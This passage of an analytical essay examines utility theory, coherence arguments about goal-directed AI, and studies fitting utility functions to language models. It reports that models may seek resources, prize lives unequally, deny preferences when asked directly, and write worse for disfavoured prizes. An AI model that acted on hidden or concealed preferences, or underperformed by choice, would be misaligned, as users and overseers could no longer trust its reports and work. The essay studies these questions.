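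To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Among other things, it implies that if a coin toss decides between two futures, the agent doesn't care which of them has an extra step put in front of it. Suppose the photographer will get either a future worth 10 or one worth 0. Scratching the lens before the good future gives an expected utility of ½ × 5 = 2.5, while scratching it before the worthless one gives ½ × 10 = 5. The photographer does care, so it violates additivity. For an agent that doesn't care,

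½[*r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(*A*)] + ½*u*(*B*) = ½*u*(*A*) + ½[*r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(*B*)],

which makes *m*(*t*) equal to 1 whenever *A* and *B* have different utilities.

Bowling and colleagues use an axiom that also allows multipliers between 0 and 1, which engineers call discount factors. They replace the even chance with chances of 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the step's discount factor. For the scratch, γ is ½, so the chances are ⅔ and ⅓. A gamble with a ⅔ chance of the scratch followed by the good future, and a ⅓ chance of the worthless future, has an expected utility of ⅔ × 5 ≈ 3.3. A gamble with a ⅔ chance of the scratch followed by the worthless future, and a ⅓ chance of the good future, has an expected utility of ⅓ × 10 ≈ 3.3. The photographer is indifferent between the two, as the axiom requires. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the original ones if and only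 if a Markov reward with such discounts represents them.

So the hypothesis holds for some goals and not others. Engineers often give a system a limit as well as something to maximize. Suppose a taxi must earn as much as possible while causing at most one scrape a month on average. Driving fast earns 10 and causes two scrapes, and driving slowly earns 6 and causes none. The taxi prefers driving slowly because driving fast breaks the limit. But a coin toss between the two earns 8 and causes one scrape on average, which is within the limit, so the taxi prefers the toss to driving slowly. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such objectives fall outside their definition of a goal, but one could equally conclude that some sensible goals aren't sums of rewards.

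They also discuss an agent that values its average total reward minus a penalty for variance, and they attribute its conflict with Markov rewards to their new axiom. But this agent can also violate independence. If the penalty is three times the variance, an even chance of 1 or 2 is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, so the agent would rather have 1 for certain, even though it prefers 2 to 1. If the description of the agent's situation includes earlier rewards, as they suggest, a Markov reward can produce the same choices, but it still won't represent the agent's ranking of lotteries.

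### Reward in training and behaviour afterwards

In these theorems, the reward represents somebody's preferences. Bowling and colleagues point out that in practice this person is often a designer, who uses the reward to train a separate system. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, the reward expresses her utilities, but that doesn't settle whether the trained system ranks lotteries as she does.

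Suppose a designer trains a robot to leave mazes by giving it a reward of 1 at the exit, and every training maze has a green lamp above the exit. Heading for the exit and heading for the lamp earn the same reward in these mazes, so the reward can't determine which policy the robot learns. If the designer then puts the robot in a maze with the lamp in a far corner, it may walk to the lamp. If it does, we would attribute to it a utility function that assigns high utility to reaching lamps, though the designer never rewarded it for reaching a lamp without an exit.

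The designer can also switch off the reward once training is over, and the robot's policy will still choose actions. The policy might not represent or predict the reward.

Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that any fixed rule assigning one action to each situation is optimal under a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it. A system trained this way to copy the backgammon program's moves would play as well as the original, even though its reward did not depend on winning.

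If training produced the highest possible expected reward in every situation, the system would always choose an option with the highest expected utility under the designer's utility function. Real training covers only some situations and usually stops short of the maximum.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if we ignore the reward and look only at behaviour, a utility function is too easy to find, because every policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function. For any given policy, one such function assigns 1 to every complete history in which all the actions are ones the policy would take, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to produce a history with utility 1, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible value.

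The proof works whatever the policy does. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives 1 to histories of uninterrupted twitching. If a policy chooses at random, we can give 1 to every history it might produce.

The result matters because many writers on AI safety expect advanced systems to be goal-directed, which roughly means that they consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Such a system might seek money or computing power because these help with almost any goal. Some of those writers supported this prediction by arguing that a capable agent must maximize expected utility. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), replied that maximizing expected utility doesn't make a system goal-directed, since any behaviour can count as maximizing it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced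 AI?* accepts this logical point.

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure to be consistent can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. That is possible, but to know which behaviour becomes more likely, we need to know what preferences systems start with and how those preferences change.

We could also restrict outcomes, for example to what a system has at the end. Paying to trade a piece of fruit away and back again is then a mistake. But as with Maurice's holidays, the axioms don't determine which description of the outcomes is right.

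A more recent defence appeals to training. By 2026 developers were using reinforcement learning on long tasks and scoring the results. A system that wastes its resources going round in circles scores badly, so training tends to remove the habit, even though it would maximise some utility function. This seems to me the best reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, but it depends on what developers reward and has little to do with the theorem. Developers can also score how a system does a task, for instance by marking it down for cheating.

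An attributed function can still be useful when it is much simpler than the behaviour it represents. If we say that the backgammon program values winning, we can predict its moves in positions we have never seen. We can't use the function in the triviality proof to predict anything, because we can't write it down until we know what the policy would do.

### The argument from exploitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital, asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular in textbooks. The usual answer is that an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. On this view, capable systems will avoid such losses, so they will behave as if they maximized expected utility.

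The argument works best against circular preferences. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The system accepts each time and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. The trader can start over. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

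This simple pump works only if the system considers one trade at a time. Suppose it knows that there will be exactly three offers and that refusing one ends the trading. It can foresee that it would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A. It prefers C to A, so it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with C for a dollar, which it prefers to keeping A. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that know all the offers in advance.

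In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that none of the theorems cited in this debate states that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid such losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem, also often cited, is about losses but assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all the axioms in 2022, but Thornley notes that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

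A critic answered Thornley with a theorem about exploitation. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between two situations, positive if it would pay to switch and negative if it would need to be paid. If no series of switches that returns to its starting point has a positive total price, the agent's preferences can't be cyclic, because a cycle would be such a series. Thornley accepts the theorem, but it rules out only cyclic preferences. It can't support completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch can already compare any two situations.

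Continuity is also hard to defend in this way. Someone who won't accept any risk of death for $100 might pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, or even one in a trillion. That may be foolish, but she gives up only money she couldn't have had without some risk of death.

Capable agents may not avoid every possible money pump. A board of three directors who vote by majority can have circular preferences. If their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Companies run by such boards survive in competitive markets, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit the circular preferences. Training probably removes the losses an AI system often meets, but it may leave circular preferences that nobody exploits, because they cause no losses.

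### Incomplete preferences

Suppose a gardening robot prefers weeding 12 square metres to weeding 11, but has no preference between watering the lawn and either weeding job. The robot has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap* between watering and weeding, which is different from being indifferent between them.

A money pump can work on this robot too. Suppose its job is to weed 12 square metres. If someone offers to let it water the lawn instead, it may accept, since it doesn't prefer weeding. If it is then offered the job of weeding 11 square metres instead of watering, it may accept again. It would then have a job it likes less than the one it started with.

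But the gardening robot could also have refused either offer without acting against its preferences. The system with circular preferences made each trade because it preferred what it was getting, while the robot's preferences only permit the trades. The money pump therefore works only if we also assume that the robot will sometimes accept both offers.

Thornley thinks a capable agent can avoid this by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the robot has given up the 12 square metres, it won't accept the 11. The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows what offers are coming and can think them through. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The rule requires it to choose C, which would go against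 its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that thought ahead would have kept A instead of leaving itself only worse options.

The rule does make the robot's choices depend on its past. After turning down the chance to weed 12 square metres, it behaves as if it preferred watering to weeding 11, which it didn't before. Someone who defines preference by choice might say that its preferences have become more complete. But the rule only excludes options worse than those the robot has given up, and many gaps in its preferences may never close. *There are no coherence theorems* claims only that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced systems to have complete preferences. One reader replied that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness, which would be true if the essay were predicting that these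 systems will have incomplete preferences.

Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962. He showed that, under suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a function that gives a higher expected value to whichever lottery the agent prefers. But such a function also ranks lotteries between which the agent has no preference, so we can't recover the gaps from it. Later theorists solved this by using a whole set of functions, as in the usual response to Wedgwood's worry about infinitely many preferences. Two are enough for the gardening robot:

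| | Weed 12 m² | Weed 11 m² | Water the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| *u*₂ | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Both functions rank 12 square metres above 11, so the robot prefers 12. Only one ranks watering above weeding, so the robot has no preference between the two tasks.

The set of utility functions also shows where the robot goes wrong in the pump. If the robot may choose any option that at least one function ranks highest, it can trade weeding 12 square metres for watering, which *u*₂ ranks higher, and then trade watering for weeding 11, which *u*₁ ranks higher. If it compares all three outcomes at the start, neither function ranks weeding 11 square metres highest, so it rejects any plan that ends there. The robot can avoid the loss without completing its preferences if it chooses a plan this way and sticks to it.

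An observer who sees the robot choose weeding half the time and watering half the time might conclude that it is indifferent and give the two jobs the same utility. Thornley suggests testing this by making one option slightly better or worse. If the robot still chooses watering about half the time when the weeding job shrinks from 12 square metres to 11, a single number for each job probably misdescribes the robot's preferences.

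## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Thornley's test requires asking an agent nearly the same question many times, which is easy to do with a language model. A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It normally picks its reply at random according to these probabilities, so it may give different answers to the same question. Since 2025, several research groups have used such answers to fit utility functions to language models. These are attributed utilities, since they come from the models' choices and not from their code or their rewards in training.

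### Asking about 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes, each described briefly, included the model getting a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They report using 18 models that anyone can download and 5 that only the developer can run, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, though an appendix lists 28 downloadable models.

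There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, too many to ask about. The researchers began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They fitted initial utilities to the answers, then asked mainly about pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had not come up much. In most experiments they asked the model each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

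To turn the answers into utilities they used a *random utility model*, which treats choice as noisy. Their version goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The utility of an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), and the agent chooses whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

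*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed frequencies. The means are the fitted utilities.

Utilities can be fitted to any set of answers, so the quality of the fit matters. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to predict comparisons they had left out of the fit. The predictions were better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the probability of a circular preference was below 1%. Deciding every comparison by coin toss would give 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

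*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to a newer model, GPT-5.1. Autenrieth wrote 144 scenarios about teaching and asked about every pair ten times, for a total of 102,960 questions. The model's preferences formed no cycle in 99.78% of the sets of three he sampled, and the utilities predicted its more frequent answer for 92.79% of pairs. This wasn't a very hard test, because many of the questions asked the model to choose between good teaching and bad. For each of 48 educational principles, Autenrieth had written one scenario that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that violated it.

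### From frequencies to distances

Suppose a model has to choose between a horse, a kayak and $10, and we give every outcome a variance of ½. The square root in the formula is then 1, so the utility of one outcome minus that of another is the number *z* for which Φ(*z*) equals how often the model chooses the first over the second.

| Choice | Frequency | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 69% | 0.5 |
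| Kayak over $10 | 84% | 1.0 |
| Horse over $10 | 93% | 1.5 |

If $10 has a utility of 0, the kayak has 1 and the horse 1.5. The last row is a check on the other two, because its difference in utility should equal the sum of theirs. If the model had chosen the horse over $10 only 75% of the time, that difference would be about 0.7, and no utilities with these variances would fit all three frequencies.

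We could add the same number to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, without changing any probability. The scale is therefore cardinal, provided the noise is normal. On this scale, the kayak is two thirds of the way from $10 to the horse.

For von Neumann and Morgenstern, "two thirds of the way" would mean that the model is indifferent between the kayak and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the horse and a one-third chance of $10. But the model has not been offered any lotteries, and the two thirds comes entirely from how consistently it chooses one thing over another. Suppes and Debreu had proposed this kind of scale for people, and it has the same weakness here. When a model chooses one option every time, we can only tell how large the difference is by comparing both options with other outcomes, where the model's choices are less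 consistent.

### The lottery test

Fitted utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities only if the model ranks lotteries in order of their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They treated each lottery as an option in its own right, fitted a utility to it from the model's choices, and compared that utility with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes.

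In the example, an even chance of the horse or $10 has an expected utility of 0.75, so the model should choose it over the kayak Φ(0.75 − 1), or about 40%, of the time. If the model does so only 31% of the time, the lottery's fitted utility is 0.5, and the error is 0.25.

If the error were zero for every lottery, the fitted utilities would be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, by the uniqueness part of the theorem. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error gets smaller as MMLU scores rise. They found the same for events whose probabilities the model must supply. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of each possible Democratic winner, weighted by the model's probabilities.

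This trend is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that ranks an even-chance lottery anywhere between its two prizes can't be wrong by more than half the difference between their utilities. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models simply no longer ranking lotteries above their best prize or below their worst.

But a model can fail this test and still satisfy all the axioms. Suppose the fitted utility of a lottery with a chance *p* of the horse, otherwise $10, is always 1.5 × *p*^1.585. For *p* = ½ this is 0.5, as before. The model ranks these lotteries by the chance of the horse, as anyone who maximizes expected utility would, and it finds the kayak as good as a 77% chance of the horse. Its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for the kayak is therefore 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the utility fitted to the frequencies is 0.67 on the same scale. The two scales differ in the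 same way as *u* and *v* did for the woman with two midpoints. An average error doesn't show whether the model violates independence or the frequencies give a different scale. To find out, one would have to find the lotteries at which the model is evenly split and check whether these ties are consistent.

### Exchange rates between lives

The result that attracts most attention in *Utility Engineering* is about the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o about different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve of the form

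*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to the utilities for each country, where *N* is the number of people. This is Bernoulli's logarithm, with lives in place of ducats. From the curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny such a preference if someone asks about it directly.

An exchange rate depends only on which amounts have equal utility, so the utilities don't need to be cardinal, though the curves do need to have the right shape. A striking rate can also come from rather weak preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.2 for both countries and *b* is higher for Japan by 0.46. Since 0.2 × ln 10 is about 0.46, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. But with the variances from the earlier example, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time,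 and over nine American lives 51% of the time. The rate is high mainly because utility rises so little with the number of lives. One should therefore check the choice frequencies behind an exchange rate before calling it a value.

### Utilities from token probabilities

With a downloadable model, one doesn't have to estimate frequencies from repeated answers. The model computes a score for every token, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities. If A and B have logits *u*_A and *u*_B, then

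*P*(A)/*P*(B) = exp[(*u*_A − *u*_B)/τ],

where τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are. If A's logit is higher by 1 and the model answers with one of these two letters, it chooses A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at a temperature of ½.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this rule is a random utility model. Adding independent noise of a particular kind to every logit and picking the highest total gives the same probabilities. The economist Daniel McFadden used the same model for people in the 1970s, but he had to infer their utilities from their choices, whereas Buchanan and Foster can read the logits directly.

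The equivalence follows mathematically from how language models produce text, so it holds whatever the text is about. If a model continues "The capital of France is", the logit for "Paris" is higher than for "Lyon", but nobody would say the model prefers Paris. Buchanan and Foster accept that the rule alone doesn't establish stable preferences, and test for those separately. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation.

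The models almost always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, their rankings contained almost no cycles, and their choices changed smoothly with the numbers. They did worse when the same portfolio appeared under two labels, because they could give one label a higher probability than the other. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others could also change the odds between those two. This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a condition that is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom and doesn't involve mixing lotteries.

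Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are relatively stable but that the intensity of their preferences is not. This would be a minor flaw for an ordinalist, who uses only the rankings, but it is serious for a utility scale built from choice frequencies, because the distances between outcomes on that scale come from those intensities.

### The order and wording of the question

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the order of the options can affect a model's answer. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B" in close cases. They interpret this as a model's way of expressing indifference when it is allowed only two answers. In both orders, GPT-4o chose the money when they raised it to $10,000 and the car when they lowered the money to $1,000. Averaging the two orders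 turns "always A" into an even split, and the utilities then fit the rest of the answers much better.

This is a good reply to the objection that order effects make the answers meaningless, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and a car. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" at every sum from $2,000 to $5,000, it would have a preferential gap by Thornley's test. Thurstone's model can't represent a gap, because it gives every outcome a single average utility.

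Averaging choice rates over the two orders also distorts the scale when a model favours one position strongly but not completely. Suppose a horse's logit is 1 higher than a kayak's, and the model adds 3 to whichever comes first. It then chooses the horse 98% of the time when the horse is first and 12% when it is second. The average is 55%, but without the bias it would be 73%. Averaging the logit differences instead gives the correct value, (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Buchanan and Foster work with logits and can remove a constant bias in this way.

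To test whether wording matters, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and put the questions after long extracts from software projects. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. This rules out the worst kind of instability, but a list that includes both an asteroid impact and a free kayak will produce high correlations even if many of the close comparisons change.

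Their test of framing was also mild. They reworded the question, for example by asking which option the model would select instead of which it prefers, whereas Tversky and Kahneman changed how the outcomes were described.

### Attitudes to risk

Other researchers have offered models lotteries over money, which is closer to what von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six fairly small models pairs of lotteries such as these:

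- a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $200;
- a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140.

They then tried almost every standard formula for utility, including Friedman and Savage's curve with its steep middle part. The best formula predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices, but only 60% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's. A coin toss would have predicted 50%. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers often interpret a utility curve without checking how well it fits. Their 94% result also needs careful interpretation, because the formula behind it doesn't assign a separate utility to each prize.

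In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied them more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that reasoned first, treated gambles almost exactly as a risk-neutral person would. Its fitted utility was close to a straight line in money, and it weighted outcomes by nearly the stated probabilities. But when the researchers told it to feel even mild fear, it never gambled.

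By contrast, all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio by the expected value of *u*(*x*) = *x* − β*x*², where *x* is the return and a positive β means risk aversion. In one of their examples, a model chooses between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. It should take the safer portfolio if β is greater than about 1.67. The formula is only an approximation, since with that β a return of 40% would have lower utility than one of 30%.

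The disagreement is probably partly due to reasoning. Buchanan and Foster's models had to answer at once, while Qwen3-4B could work out the average payoffs first. A model that does this and then picks the larger number has a linear utility function, but it may only be treating the question as arithmetic. But reasoning can't fully explain how well utilities fit, because the DeepSeek model whose choices Wang and colleagues could hardly predict was also a reasoning model.

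### Utility functions from contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, came closest to von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure because they looked for points of indifference. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a small programming task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. Before deciding, it had to state its chance of success. They repeated this with 512 different sequences of contracts, built so that half the tasks were too hard.

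For each level of accumulated profit *w*, they found the threshold *p* that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. At the threshold the model should be indifferent, so

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

If we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, the thresholds determine all the other utilities. For example, if the threshold is always 0.6, then *u*(−1) = −1.5 and *u*(2) ≈ 1.67. Going from −$1 to $0 adds 1.5 to utility, the next dollar adds 1, and the one after that adds 0.67.

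Every model was risk-averse at every level of profit and overestimated its chances. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally given the probabilities they stated, and that they did badly because those probabilities were too high.

They give two reasons for calling the decisions rational. One is that the thresholds predicted nearly all of them. That is real evidence, though a model that accepted every contract would pass this test as well. The other is that the utility functions always rise with profit, but this follows from the method. The equation can be rearranged as

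*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)],

and the right-hand side is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1 if the previous step was positive. No pattern of such thresholds could have produced a utility function that falls.

The finding of risk aversion assumes that a model acts on the probabilities it states. Suppose a model accepts a contract only if it has stated a chance of at least 70%, but it has learned from its failures to treat a stated 70% as a real 50%. It is then neutral about risk, yet it makes the same decisions as a risk-averse model that takes its stated chances at face value, just as two sets of beliefs and desires fitted the woman who left her umbrella at home. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted only about half the contracts, while its stated chances fell much less. Barkan and colleagues regard this as a sign of high risk aversion, but the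 model could equally have learned to discount its own estimates.

### Fitted utilities as incentives

If fitted utilities measure a model's preferences, they should help to predict what it does when it isn't asked to compare outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still only stating what they would choose, without a list of options.

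Zhou and Ackerman (2026) designed a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

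They then gave the models writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two texts was better, without knowing about the prizes. There were 8,400 comparisons.

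Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompts in other ways, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the first text won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize against low-utility prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do its best against not urging it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
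| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The prize with high fitted utility did not produce reliably better writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging the model did in 25. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

Urging the models improved their work, so they were evidently not doing their best before. This answers the objection that a model loses nothing by writing well and could therefore maximize its utility by doing its best for either prize. Even a prize of 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with no prize.

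A better objection is that the models may not have taken the sponsor seriously. People don't work harder for a prize they believe is imaginary either. The models wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so they didn't simply ignore it. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a mild form of refusal.

The result also doesn't extend to all behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This makes some sense, because advising someone where to donate is itself a choice between outcomes and resembles the questions researchers use to obtain the utilities.

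### What a model wants and what is good for it

Mazeika and colleagues believe that their results point to real values inside the models. They also cite the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. A simple linear formula applied to these activations predicts a model's preferences, in larger models almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Someone who thinks utility is a mental quantity needs evidence beyond choices, such as this. But the researchers trained the formula on the model's choices, so it will pick up anything in the activations that helps to predict them. That could be a desire or information about which outcomes most people would like.

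Another of their experiments makes it harder to interpret the utilities as the model's own desires. They told a language model that it was a particular American politician, repeated this for several politicians, and fitted utilities to its answers in each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. It would be odd to conclude that the model wants both what Sanders wants and what Trump wants. When the prompt doesn't mention a role, the utilities may similarly belong to the assistant that developers have trained the model to portray.

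Developers can also change that assistant's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have whatever degree of risk aversion they specified. A model's utilities can therefore reflect its latest round of training as much as anything deeper in the model. Changing with training doesn't make them unreal, since upbringing also changes what people want.

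Zhou and Ackerman reach the opposite conclusion to Mazeika and colleagues. They think the usual methods don't find desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences would motivate an animal, and that an objectionable preference is therefore not necessarily a danger. Their experiment supports the first claim for writing tasks. The second claim calls for more caution, because a model that won't work harder for one nationality may still favour it when asked to distribute aid.

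They also suggest that the models may lack the feelings that accompany such motivation in people. This inference is weak even if the models have no motivation at all, because a person can enjoy a sunny day without having done anything to bring it about.

Mazeika and colleagues call GPT-4o selfish because it ranks its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a unit that health economists use for patients. It is unclear what such a year would mean for GPT-4o. The answers show how the model ranks a sentence about its wellbeing, but they don't show that it has any. Even if it does, we would still need an argument that what it prefers is good for it, as we do for people. The same method also assigns utilities to events that would make no obvious difference to the model, such as the discovery of a new species in the Amazon or a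 rise in interest rates.
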